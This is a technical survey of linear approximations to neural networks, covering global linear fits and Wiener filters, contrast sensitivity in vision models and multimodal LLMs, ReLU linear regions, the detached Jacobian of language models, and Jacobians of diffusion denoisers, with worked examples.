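Once linearised, all the networks had almost the same reconstruction error, between 12.5 and 12.7, whatever their depth or type of unit. This is expected if training went well, because the global fit to a network that has learned its task perfectly is provably the optimal linear solution.

Let t be the clean image and x the degraded one. The perfect network returns f(x) = E[t | x], the average clean image given the degraded one. Its global fit without an intercept is

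W = E[f(x) xᵀ] E[x xᵀ]⁻¹

Put E[t | x] in place of f(x). Since x is fixed inside the conditional average, it can move inside:

E[ E[t | x] xᵀ ] = E[ E[t xᵀ | x] ] = E[t xᵀ]

The last step holds because averaging within each value of x and then over all values of x is the same as averaging over everything. Therefore

W = E[t xᵀ] E[x xᵀ]⁻¹

which is the optimal linear solution. The network has dropped out of the formula. Any two networks that reach the optimum have the same global fit, even if one has two layers and the other eight, so the matrix reflects the images, the blur and the noise, and carries no information about the mechanism. With an intercept the proof is the same, with covariances in place of the raw products.

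The two-pixel images make this concrete. The clean difference d is ½ or −½, and the noise is between −½ and ½, so the sign of the noisy d always reveals the clean value. The perfect network returns ½ when d is positive and −½ when it is negative, and makes no errors at all. Its global fit has the gain

E[d · ½ sign(d)] / E[d²] = (¼)/(⅓) = 0.75

This equals the gain of the optimal linear solution. The matrix has a mean squared error of 0.0625, the same as any other optimal linear method, but the matrix alone doesn't show that the network it came from is a switch with a jump at zero.

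Real networks don't reach the optimum, but they don't have to. The proof only used the fact that the error t − f(x) is uncorrelated with the input. In general

W_opt − W = E[(t − f(x)) xᵀ] E[x xᵀ]⁻¹

so the difference between the two matrices is the linear fit to the network's own mistakes. A network can make large mistakes and still have the optimal linear solution as its global fit, provided that no linear function of the input predicts those mistakes. Training tends to remove the predictable ones early, because they are easy to correct. In a network with a trainable matrix running directly from input to output, the correlation is exactly zero on the training set wherever training has fully converged, because otherwise a change to that matrix would reduce the error.

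Small differences between the matrices also have little effect on the error. The mean squared error of any matrix W is that of the optimal matrix W_opt plus the average of |(W − W_opt)x|², which is quadratic in the difference. The imperfect two-pixel network from earlier, with g(d) = 1.5d − d³, has a global gain of 0.9, which is 20% higher than the optimal 0.75, but its linearised error of 0.070 is only 12% higher than the minimum. Matrices with errors between 12.5 and 12.7 are therefore about equally good at the task, but they could differ somewhat more than their errors do.

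A short calculation also shows why such a matrix can look like human contrast sensitivity. At one frequency, let S be the power of the clean images, H the gain of the blur and N the power of the noise. A linear filter with gain w has the error (1 − wH)²S + w²N, which is smallest when

w = HS / (H²S + N)

This is the Wiener filter, the classical linear method for restoring images. Photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, and blur mainly affects high ones. If N = 1, and S and H are 1,000 and 1 for coarse patterns, 100 and 0.6 for medium ones, and 5 and 0.05 for fine ones, the best gains are 1.00, 1.62 and 0.25. The gain peaks at medium frequencies because the filter boosts medium patterns to undo the blur and suppresses fine ones, which are mostly noise.

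In the table, the linearised network has a lower error (12.5) than the optimal linear solution (13.1). This is possible because the optimal solution is guaranteed to have the lowest error of any matrix only on the images used to fit it. Li and colleagues fitted it to the training images but measured the errors on test images, where a matrix does worse if it has fitted chance patterns in its training set. As a rule of thumb, this overfitting raises a regression's squared error on new data by a fraction p/N, where p is the number of inputs and N the number of examples. With 1,000 inputs and 20,000 examples, the increase is 5%.

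Fitting the network's outputs is less prone to this problem. Clean images contain details that can't be recovered from the degraded versions, and these details act as noise in the regression targets. The network's outputs don't contain them. The network also uses the same filters at every position, so it has already averaged out many chance patterns before the regression starts. The optimal linear solution lacks this averaging because it uses a separate weight for every pair of pixels. Any systematic difference between the training and test images could add to the gap.

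### An earlier matrix and its eigenvectors

Li and colleagues took their regression method from *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*. Its networks received ordinary RGB values, so a true Jacobian at zero would have described their response to very dark images instead of faint patterns on grey.

Most of the networks were small, with two or four hidden layers of sigmoid units, and learned to remove noise, blur or both from photographs. The fitted matrix for a two-layer restoration network acted on patches of 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, so it was 768 × 768. It was nearly symmetric, and its rows were roughly shifted copies of each other, as one would expect from a network that processes all positions alike. Its eigenvectors were wave patterns of various frequencies. Those with the largest eigenvalues varied from dark to light, and those with smaller eigenvalues also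 varied from pink to green or from yellow-orange to blue. Human vision encodes colour along similar opposed pairs, although nobody had built them into the network.

The gains also depended on the task, as expected from the Wiener formula. Networks trained to remove noise passed low frequencies and suppressed high ones. Networks trained to remove blur boosted high frequencies, and those trained to do both combined the two patterns.

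The globally fitted matrix did correctly predict a behaviour that was not used to fit it, in networks that were close to linear on photographs. In a colour-matching test, people see a patch as shifted away from the surrounding colour, but the small networks shifted it towards that colour. The matrix predicts this because it blurs colour over a wide area and so mixes the surround into the patch.

The work reports how much of each network's response the linear approximation captured:

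| Network | Share of response captured | Error in denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 94% | 11% |
| Four hidden layers | 95% | 10% |
| 17-layer denoiser | 40% | 2% |

These shares are fractions of the output's total energy, not R² values. The total includes mean brightness, which a matrix reproduces easily. If the mean accounts for 80% of the energy, a matrix that misses 6% of the total misses 30% of the variance, for an R² of 0.70.

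The low figure of 40% for the 17-layer network fits the general pattern that a network can only beat linear methods by a wide margin if it is far from linear. The exact value is puzzling, though, because the same work found that this network returned the noise-free illusion images almost unchanged, and a network that returns its input is perfectly linear, with the identity as its matrix. The figure can only make sense for other inputs, presumably noisy ones, and even for those it is surprisingly low for a measure that includes mean brightness.

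### Other measurements of contrast sensitivity in networks

Networks that classify images have no output image to compare with the input, so researchers must measure their response to a grating another way. Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner (2023), in *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks*, gave 240 pretrained networks the same kind of test that people take, in which the observer decides which of two images contains a grating. A classifier trained on each network's internal features made the decision. Human-like curves appeared most clearly in networks trained for low-level tasks such as denoising, which agrees with the results for autoencoders.

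For faint gratings, all such methods start from the Jacobian of the features at grey and differ in how they reduce it to one number. Suppose a coarse grating of contrast c changes two features by (3c, 0), and a fine one of the same contrast changes them by (0, c). If sensitivity is measured by the length of the change, the network is three times as sensitive to the coarse grating, but a classifier that weights the features by 1 and 3 responds equally to both. Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) object in *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* that the read-out affects the measured curve, and that a network can get credit for good results that come from a clever read-out. They point out that the retina isn't a good model of the rest of the visual brain just because it already contains all the information needed for any visual task.

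Training a network for detection changes the result even more. In *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns* (2019), a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, learned to detect gratings in noise. Its sensitivity was on average less than 3% below that of the ideal observer, the best possible detector. The sensitivity of a support vector machine, a simpler classifier, was 63% below. The network's sensitivity curve therefore mostly reflects the stimuli and the noise, much as the global fit of a perfect restoration network reflects photographs and blur.

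Cai and colleagues tested the image encoders of 45 models by measuring the angle between the features of a pattern and those of a uniform field, without using trained classifiers. They had to modify the models to accept fractional pixel values, because the steps between 8-bit values are often larger than human detection thresholds. If inputs are rounded, a faint enough grating is identical to plain grey, so the angle is zero for every network, whatever its Jacobian.

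None of the 45 models matched human detection thresholds. A few had a sensitivity peak at middle frequencies, including the autoencoder's encoder in the image generator Stable Diffusion, but that encoder lost far more sensitivity at low frequencies than people do. Others, such as OpenCLIP, which was trained on captioned images, responded erratically across frequencies.

The models did better on masking, in which the observer has to detect a faint pattern on top of a stronger one. A linear approximation for this task is taken around a patterned image instead of a grey one. OpenCLIP and DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, roughly reproduced how human thresholds rise with background contrast. Cai and colleagues suggest that overlapping patterns are common in photographs, while barely visible patterns on uniform backgrounds are rare. If so, a grey image is convenient for computing a Jacobian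 but unrepresentative of photographs.

Cai and colleagues also object to treating the contrast sensitivity function as a description of vision in general, as they say Li and colleagues and Akbarinia and colleagues do. (They also criticize both for relying on a trained classifier, but Li and colleagues did not use one.) Their evidence is a classic experiment by Georgeson and Sullivan, in which people adjusted the contrast of one grating until it looked as strong as another of a different frequency. At low contrast, the settings followed the sensitivity curve. At high contrast, gratings of equal physical contrast looked about equally strong regardless of frequency.

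No fixed linear filter can do this, because its gains favour the same frequencies at every contrast. The human curve is therefore also a local description, valid near threshold. Li and colleagues' global fits come from photographs, which are mostly well above threshold, so checking them against the human curve compares a summary of strong patterns with a measurement of faint ones. This objection is limited, because threshold data can still help predict how strong patterns look. In their paper on *castleCSF*, a model of human sensitivity, Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024) note that such data explain how the appearance of strong contrast changes with brightness.

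Chatbots that accept images can be tested more directly, without access to their features or a choice of distance. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) presented filtered noise at 160 contrast levels to eight open models and asked each model whether it could see a pattern. The threshold was the contrast at which a model answered yes half of the time.

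The researchers tested 25 wordings of the question, and some models' answers changed considerably between them. A yes-or-no answer also reflects both a model's ability to detect something and its tendency to answer yes. The contrast levels were about 0.005 apart, which makes sensitivities much above 200 hard to measure.

None of the eight models matched the human curve in both shape and scale. The three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL matched the shape best, with a correlation of 0.86, but its error in absolute sensitivity was 131.6, tied for the largest. LLaVA-1.5 had the smallest error, 109.8, but a correlation of only 0.54. Correlation ignores overall scale, so a network whose gains are all a hundred times too small can still have a perfect correlation with the human curve.

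Vila-Tomás and colleagues propose testing networks on ten properties of early human vision instead of one curve. They class four as linear, including the sensitivity curves for brightness and for colour. They class the other six as nonlinear, including saturation at high contrast and the effect of a background on the visibility of a pattern. Of the three models they compared, the one with parameters taken from experiments on people behaved most like human vision, ahead of a network trained on image quality and another trained on image segmentation. A single matrix, however it is obtained, could pass at most the four linear tests.

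## Networks that are exactly linear at a single input

Almost every input to a ReLU network is surrounded by a region where the local linear approximation is exact. If the network also has no bias terms, multiplying an input by the Jacobian at that input gives the output. Language models have neither property, but one can construct a matrix for them that mimics the second.

### Linear regions

At any given x, each ReLU unit is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. Take a network with two hidden layers, and let D₁ and D₂ be their diagonal matrices of slopes, as before. Then

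f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

As long as no unit switches, D₁ and D₂ stay constant, and multiplying out gives f(x) = Jx + a, where

J = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁  and  a = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃

The matrix J is the Jacobian, and the vector a is the total contribution of the biases. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives the same expansion for any number of layers. The expansion also covers convolutions, skip connections and average pooling, which are all linear, and max pooling, which is linear as long as the same pixel in each window has the largest value.

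Inputs that switch on the same units form a linear region. Inside it, the signal arriving at each unit is a linear function of x plus a constant, so each unit switches at a flat boundary. The region is the set of points on the correct side of every boundary, so it is a convex polytope. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, use this to replace a classifier with an equivalent collection of linear classifiers, one per region, so two inputs in the same region get the same explanation.

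The distance from an input x to the nearest boundary of its linear region is the smallest value of |gᵢ(x)| / |∇gᵢ(x)| over all units, where gᵢ(x) is the signal arriving at unit i. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, use the same idea to find the boundaries along a line. Their algorithm finds where each unit would switch, steps just past the first such point, updates the matrices and repeats.

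A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ regions, one for each on-off combination of its units, but most of these combinations are geometrically impossible. Ten units in one hidden layer have 1,024 combinations. With two inputs, they can form at most 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 regions, by a bound that Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) quote in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*. Trained networks usually have fewer regions than such bounds allow.

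### Changing the contrast without bias terms

Suppose that every bias is zero. Multiplying the input by a positive number c then multiplies the signal at every first-layer unit by c. This doesn't change any signs, so the same units stay on and their outputs also grow by a factor of c. The same argument applies to each later layer. Since a is zero as well, it follows that

f(x) = J(x)x,  f(cx) = c f(x)  and  J(cx) = J(x)

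If an image is measured relative to grey, multiplying it by c changes its contrast. Raising the contrast of a photograph from 5% to 50% makes the output ten times larger and leaves the gain unchanged. The gain can differ between photographs. It can also differ between a photograph and its negative, because the argument fails when c is negative.

These identities also show why such a network has no useful Jacobian at grey. A small step from zero in the direction x changes the output at the rate

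[f(cx) − f(0)]/c = f(x)

for every positive c. If a Jacobian existed at zero, this rate would equal J(0)x for every x, so f would be linear everywhere. A bias-free ReLU network that is not linear therefore has a kink at zero, where many regions meet. Software may hide this. PyTorch, a common programming library, sets the slope of a ReLU at exactly zero to 0, so for a plain layered network without biases it returns a matrix of zeros at the grey field.

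The global linear fit doesn't depend on contrast either. Rescaling all inputs by c multiplies both Cov(f(x), x) and Cov(x) by c², which cancels in W. For one hidden layer there is an explicit formula if x and −x are equally likely. A ReLU returns (z + |z|)/2, and the part with |z| is uncorrelated with the input, so

W = ½ W₂W₁

The Jacobian at an input is W₂D₁W₁, which weights each unit by 1 or 0, while the global fit weights every unit by 1/2. The two matrices can differ greatly at every contrast, so a network can have constant gain along each direction and still be far from linear.

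*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) uses the identities to calculate how much each input contributes to an output. A standard method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight path from a baseline to the input, which usually takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. Without biases, the gradient is constant along the path from zero, so one calculation is enough. The contribution of input i is xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ, and the contributions add up exactly to the output. Hesse and colleagues report that removing the biases had only a minor effect on accuracy in the two applications they tested.

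In Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025), researchers trained bias-free networks to predict traits from simulated genomes, then averaged the Jacobians over the test set. The average recovered the true additive effect of each gene. The researchers also recovered interactions between pairs of genes by averaging the Jacobian separately for each combination of the two. A single averaged matrix would have hidden these interactions.

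### Changing the contrast with bias terms

Most ReLU networks have biases. Write f_b for a network whose biases are b, and feed it the input cx. The first layer receives

W₁(cx) + b₁ = c(W₁x + b₁/c)

A ReLU lets the positive factor c pass through, so the second layer receives c times what it would have received from x with the first bias divided by c. Its own bias can be written as c(b₂/c), and the factor c comes out again. Repeating this to the last layer proves that

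f_b(cx) = c f_{b/c}(x)

Raising the contrast is therefore equivalent to shrinking all the biases and then scaling up the output. As c grows, b/c goes to zero, so f_b(cx)/c approaches f₀(x), the output of the bias-free version. Hein and colleagues prove that an input scaled up far enough enters a region it never leaves. From there on, the output is c f₀(x) plus a constant, which matters less as c grows.

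Hein and colleagues conclude that, under a mild condition, scaling up almost any input eventually pushes a classifier's confidence in one class toward 100%, even if the input is noise. Pixel values have a limited range, though, so an image may never reach its last region. Whether the bias-free version describes a vision network at the highest possible contrast depends on how large the biases are compared with the signals.

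At low contrast, the biases decide which units are on. If no unit is exactly at its switching point when the input is zero (grey), that input lies inside a linear region, and f(cx) = f(0) + cJ(0)x holds exactly as the contrast c increases from zero until the first unit switches. A first-layer unit with weights w and bias b switches at c = −b/(w·x) if that number is positive, so networks with larger biases tend to have a wider range of contrasts over which J(0) is exact.

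Two small networks show what can happen in between:

- clipping network: relu(x + 1) − relu(x − 1) − 1
- threshold network: relu(x − 1) − relu(−x − 1)

The clipping network returns x when x is between −1 and 1, −1 when x is lower, and 1 when x is higher. The threshold network is the earlier unit with a dead zone, built from two ReLUs.

| Input | Clipping network: output | Gain | Threshold network: output | Gain |
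|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 99 | 0.99 |

Deleting the biases gives the limits. The clipping network becomes relu(x) − relu(x), which is zero, and the threshold network becomes relu(x) − relu(−x), which is x. A single ReLU never saturates for positive inputs, but a combination of two does when their slopes cancel. We therefore can't predict whether a network's gain will rise or fall with contrast just from knowing that it has ReLU units. Some of the deeper vision autoencoders responded in proportion to contrast, as a ReLU network does when its biases are negligible.

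The outputs of the two networks always add up to x, so their global slopes add up to 1 for any distribution of inputs. For Gaussian inputs with standard deviation 3, the dead-zone unit has a global slope of 0.739, so the clipping network's global slope is 0.261. The clipping network's Jacobian at zero is 1. Used as a linear approximation on these inputs, it has an R² of −5.2, compared with 0.74 for the global fit. The Jacobian approximation is exact for about a quarter of the inputs and badly wrong for most of the others.

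At an input of 10, the clipping network has a Jacobian of 0, so J(x)x is 0 although the output is 1. The whole output comes from the constant a. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) divides this constant among the biases:

f(x) = J(x)x + Σ bₖ ∂f/∂bₖ

The formula follows from the scaling identity, by which multiplying the input and all the biases by c multiplies the output by c. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) points out that the bias sum is constant within a region. The sum therefore matters when explaining an output but doesn't affect how the output responds to small changes in the input.

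### Lesion contrast in a CT denoiser

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Local linearity analysis of deep learning CT denoising algorithms*, measured how far linear regions extend in a real network. They trained a ReLU network to remove noise from chest CT scans, using 2,900 image slices and simulated scans at an eighth of the normal X-ray dose. They linearised the network around an image of a lung with a uniform round lesion 9 mm across. The lesion's contrast is the difference between how strongly it and its surroundings absorb X-rays, measured per millimetre.

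The researchers raised the lesion's contrast from 0.007 to 0.04 per mm and recorded which units were on, using steps of 0.0000002 so that at most one unit switched at a time. Over the whole range, the image passed through 33,992 linear regions, which were on average about five steps wide, or roughly 0.01% of the starting contrast. Strictly, a Jacobian that holds over such a narrow range cannot be used to predict what happens to a more visible lesion.

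However, the Jacobians in neighbouring regions were very similar. There is a simple reason to expect this. When one unit switches, a single entry of one D matrix changes between 0 and 1, so the Jacobian changes by

± u vᵀ

where v is the gradient of the signal arriving at the unit and u is the effect of the unit's output on the network's output. This is one unit's contribution out of a very large number. The output itself does not jump, because the unit's signal is zero at the moment it switches. Many small changes can still add up to a large one, so the number of regions reveals little about how much the network bends.

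Li, Wang and colleagues therefore merged regions by testing how well the Jacobian at one expansion point predicted the output for other images. For each image, they found the largest percentage error anywhere in the image. If that error was below a chosen threshold, they counted the image as part of the same approximate region. Otherwise they added another expansion point. Four points were enough to cover lesion contrasts from 0.001 to 0.08 per mm together with background intensities from 0 to 0.04 per mm. A stricter threshold would require more points.

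The researchers then computed the singular value decomposition of the Jacobians at two of these points and added noise to the images. They treated patterns with singular values above 0.1 as preserved and the rest as attenuated. The attenuated part was fine-grained and looked like noise. The network removed more noise from uniform areas than from the edges of the lesion, and the amount it removed depended strongly on the background intensity. One matrix fitted to all scans would blend these different filters.

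With 100 samples of noise, the linear approximation matched the network well at one of the two points, but at the other it got only the overall amount of remaining noise right, not its location in the image. The merging had involved testing changes in contrast and background, and a matrix that works for those may not work for noise, which moves the input in many other directions. The study also followed only one lesion shape in one network.

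Other work supports the idea that many regions are redundant. Gamba and colleagues trained image classifiers of increasing width on data in which 20% of the labels were wrong. They measured nonlinearity by drawing a straight line between the outputs for two images and adding up how far the network's outputs departed from that line between the two images. The number of regions kept growing with width, but the departure from the line rose and then fell, following the test error, so the largest networks had the most regions but were not the most nonlinear. Plate and colleagues merged regions by adjusting biases and combining units that switch at similar inputs. This cut optimisation time on a chemical engineering problem by 40% to 50%, and the solutions differed from the reference by less than 1%.

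The Jacobian can thus remain useful after the input leaves its region. In *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*, Adams and Venturi (2026) report that a linear approximation of networks with leaky ReLU units accurately predicted the statistics of the outputs, even for fairly large random changes in the input. Leaky ReLU units have a small slope instead of zero when off. Predicting the mean and spread of many outputs is easier than predicting each one, because individual errors can cancel.

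### The detached Jacobian of a language model

A language model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a vector called an embedding, and uses these embeddings to compute a vector that determines the next token. Many current models have no biases in their linear layers, but they still don't satisfy f(x) = J(x)x because they contain smooth gates, attention and normalisation. Building on work with bias-free image denoisers, Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, found a way to get a matrix that does give the model's output when multiplied by the input.

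The method writes each operation as A(x)x, a matrix that depends on the input times the input itself. It runs the model once on a prompt, then holds every A(x) fixed at the value it had during that run:

- A Swish unit returns x · sigmoid(x). The method freezes the sigmoid, so the unit becomes multiplication by a constant.
- A SwiGLU unit, used in Llama 3, returns Swish(Wx) times Zx, where W and Z are weight matrices. The method freezes Swish(Wx) and leaves Zx free.
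- Normalisation divides a vector by its typical size. The method freezes the divisor.
- Attention mixes information from different tokens, using weights computed from those tokens. The method freezes the weights and leaves the information they mix free.

The software treats the frozen quantities as constants when it computes derivatives, which leaves the output unchanged. The resulting detached Jacobian has one matrix J⁺ᵢ for each token, and the output equals the sum of J⁺ᵢxᵢ over all tokens.

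Golden tested models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Mistral Ministral and OLMo 2 families. The largest was a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The relative error was about 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit numbers and 10⁻³ with 16-bit numbers. The journal version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), reports errors below 10⁻¹³ in double precision for models up to Qwen 3 14B. The error shrinks as numerical precision increases, as expected if the identity is exact and the only error comes from rounding.

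This accuracy confirms that the calculation is right, but it is weak evidence that the matrix explains the model, because infinitely many matrices turn one given vector into another. For SwiGLU, one could also freeze Zx and the sigmoid and leave Wx free. For example, a unit that returns Swish(x₁) · x₂ outputs 5.28 when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3. Both choices reproduce this output exactly, but Golden's gives the row (0, 1.76), which attributes all of it to x₂, while the other gives (2.64, 0), which attributes all of it to x₁.

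The detached Jacobian also differs from the true derivative. By the product rule, the derivative of A(x)x has a second term, which describes how A changes with x, and freezing removes it. For a Swish unit at x = 2:

| | Slope | Slope × 2 (output: 1.762) | Predicted output at 2.1 (actual: 1.871) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detached | 0.881 | 1.762 | 1.850 |
| Ordinary derivative | 1.091 | 2.182 | 1.871 |

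In the last column, the local linear approximation around 2 predicts the new output almost perfectly, while the detached slope misses about a fifth of the change. Golden found that the ordinary Jacobian times the input is far from a language model's output, but the ordinary Jacobian is meant to predict small changes. In a bias-free ReLU network, A(x) equals the ordinary Jacobian because A(x) is constant within each region.

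The ordinary and detached Jacobians differ especially strongly for normalisation. Doubling a vector before normalisation leaves the result almost unchanged, and the ordinary Jacobian correctly has almost no slope in that direction, but the detached Jacobian predicts that the result will double.

The matrix is exact only at the input where it was computed, although Golden's first title calls the models locally linear. Golden states that the matrix will be "extremely different" a short distance away, and the journal version calls the models "pointwise" linear. Arcadia Science uses the same word to distinguish them from piecewise linear ReLU networks, which are linear throughout a region around each input. Golden argues that the lack of such a region matters less for language models, because real prompts use only a fixed set of embeddings. But this also makes changing a single word a large jump,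 which changes the gates and attention weights, so the old matrix does not predict the new output.

Golden then examined the matrices' singular values using the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. The stable rank is 1 when only one singular value is nonzero, and singular values of 10, 1 and 1 give 1.02. Averaged over 100 short phrases, the stable rank of the matrix for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B.

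The dominant patterns were often readable. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". The input patterns of its matrices matched words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the output patterns matched possible next words, including "most" and "first". In Qwen 3 14B, patterns in early layers were unintelligible, but related words became clear from about layer 25.

Golden concludes that language models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces, but the evidence supports this only for one prompt at a time. A single pattern can dominate the matrix for each prompt, and that pattern can be completely different for another prompt. A model could therefore use thousands of directions across all prompts and still have a stable rank near 1 at each of them.

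In a steering experiment, Golden computed a detached Jacobian at a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and mixed the result into the model's own activity at that layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Gemma 3 12B, asked to continue a sentence about a trip to New York, made up a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". These pilot results, from three models, show that the matrix can carry a concept into new text. They also show that the matrix does not predict the model's normal response to a new prompt, because if it did, mixing in its output would not have changed the subject.

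### Why zero is a poor expansion point for a transformer

A grey image is at least a meaningful input. The equivalent for a transformer, the type of network behind these language models, would be an input with every embedding set to zero. Ordinary prompts contain no such embeddings, and normalisation makes the derivative at that input misleading.

A common form of normalisation returns x/√(mean(x²) + ε), where mean(x²) is the average of the squared entries of x and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. At x = 0 the denominator is √ε, so the slope is 1/√ε, which is 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶. In the table below, the size of a vector is the square root of mean(x²).

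| Size of input | Actual size of output | Size predicted from the slope at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0995 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.707 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1,000 |

The prediction works only for vectors much smaller than √ε, or 0.001. The slope also depends on ε, which engineers choose for numerical stability, not to set the slope. Making ε a hundred times smaller would raise the slope to 10,000 and hardly affect the output for ordinary inputs. With ε = 0, the layer would have no derivative at zero.

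The problem gets worse in a complete model. In a bias-free transformer, every layer receives zero when all the embeddings are zero, so each normalisation step adds another factor of 1,000 to the paths that run through it. A SwiGLU unit multiplies two quantities that are both zero at this input, so its slope is zero and it contributes nothing to the Jacobian. All attention scores are also zero, so each token attends equally to every unmasked token. A useful expansion point therefore has to come from real text, as in the Jacobian lens, which averages ordinary Jacobians over many prompts.

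## Image denoisers and diffusion models at different noise levels

A denoiser takes a noisy image and estimates the clean one. The noisy image is x = t + sn, where t is the clean image, n is standard Gaussian noise in every pixel, and s is the noise level. As with the vision autoencoders, the output that minimizes expected squared error is E[t | x], the average clean image given the noisy one. When the noise is heavy, many clean images could have produced x, and their average is blurry.

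A diffusion model generates images with a denoiser that has learned many noise levels. It starts from pure noise at a high level and works down. In the version that Li, Dai and Qu (2024) study in *Understanding Generalizability of Diffusion Models Requires Rethinking the Hidden Gaussian Structure*, a step from level s to a lower level s′ replaces x with

(s′/s) x + (1 − s′/s) D(x)

where D(x) is the denoised image. They examine ten levels from 80 down to 0.002, for images whose pixel values run from −1 to 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.5. At the top level the image is completely hidden, and at the bottom one the noise is invisible. The denoiser is a different function at each level, so one can fit a matrix at each level and compare it with the Jacobians at individual noisy images.

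### The best linear denoiser

Let C be the covariance matrix of the clean images. The noise is independent of the image, so Cov(t, x) = C and Cov(x) = C + s²I, where I is the identity matrix. Ordinary regression then gives the optimal linear solution

W = C (C + s²I)⁻¹

which acts on the difference between the noisy image and the mean image. This is the Wiener filter from the vision autoencoders, without the blur.

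The eigenvectors of C are the principal components, the independent patterns in which the images vary. The filter multiplies a pattern with variance λ by a gain of λ/(λ + s²). The table gives the gains for one strong and one weak pattern.

| Pattern | Gain at noise level 1 | Gain at noise level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, variance 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Weak, variance 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

In photographs, the strong patterns are coarse features such as lighting and layout, and the weak ones are fine details. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (Wang and Vastola, 2024) works out what a diffusion model would do if it used this formula at every noise level. Each pattern would change fastest when the noise level passed that pattern's standard deviation, which is 10 for the strong pattern and 1 for the weak one. The layout would therefore appear before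 the details, as it does in real diffusion models.

In practice, C must be estimated from a limited number of images. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, show that having too few images has the same average effect as using a larger noise variance in the formula. If that variance rose from 1 to 2, the weak pattern's gain would fall from 0.50 to 0.33 but the strong pattern's gain would hardly change, so fine details take the most data to learn.

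### A signal with only two values

The formula uses only the mean and covariance of the images. To see what it misses, suppose that the clean signal is a single number that is 1 or −1 equally often. Given a noisy value x, the odds in favour of 1 are e^(2x/s²), so the best estimate is

D(x) = tanh(x/s²)

This is an S-shaped curve that gets steeper as the noise falls. The signal has variance 1, so the best linear gain is 1/(1 + s²).

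| Noise level s | Gain of global linear fit | Slope of D at x = 1 | R² of global fit | Error of best linear denoiser | Error of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.083 | 0.001 |

At s = 3 the curve is almost straight over the usual range of inputs, so the local and global slopes are nearly equal. At s = 0.3 the global fit still has an R² of 0.92, because the input and output are both close to 1 or −1. But the denoiser returns almost exactly 1 or −1 and removes nearly all the noise, while the line lets 92% of it through. Even the averaged Jacobian is only 0.015 at this noise level.

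The local slope has a precise meaning for the best possible denoiser. The weight of each clean image t in the average E[t | x] is proportional to its prior probability times exp(−|x − t|²/2s²). Differentiating this factor with respect to x multiplies it by (t − x)/s². Carrying that through the weighted average, the terms in x cancel and leave

J(x) = Cov(t | x) / s²

The Jacobian shows how the clean images that remain possible differ from one another. *On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising* (2023) uses this identity to find the main directions of uncertainty without storing the full matrix. If the clean images have a Gaussian distribution, the remaining uncertainty is the same for every noisy image, so J is constant and equals C(C + s²I)⁻¹. A single matrix then describes the denoiser completely. In the two-valued example at s = 0.3, however, the uncertainty is almost zero at most inputs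 and large near x = 0.

### Filters that follow edges

The output of a ReLU denoiser without bias terms exactly equals its Jacobian at the noisy image times that image, by the scaling identity. Row i of the Jacobian therefore contains the weights that combine the noisy pixels into output pixel i. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) plotted these rows as small images in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*.

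The weights in each row added up to one, so each output pixel was a weighted average of noisy pixels, though a few weights were negative. In smooth areas the filter covered a broad patch, and near an edge it stayed on one side. With more noise, the filters widened but still stayed within the edges. A classical Wiener filter also widens as the noise increases, but it uses the same weights everywhere in the image, so it blurs across edges.

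The singular value decomposition gave a similar result. At a noise level of 50, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, most singular values were close to zero. Each large singular value had nearly identical input and output patterns, which resembled features of the underlying clean image. The network was therefore roughly projecting each noisy image onto a small set of patterns specific to that image.

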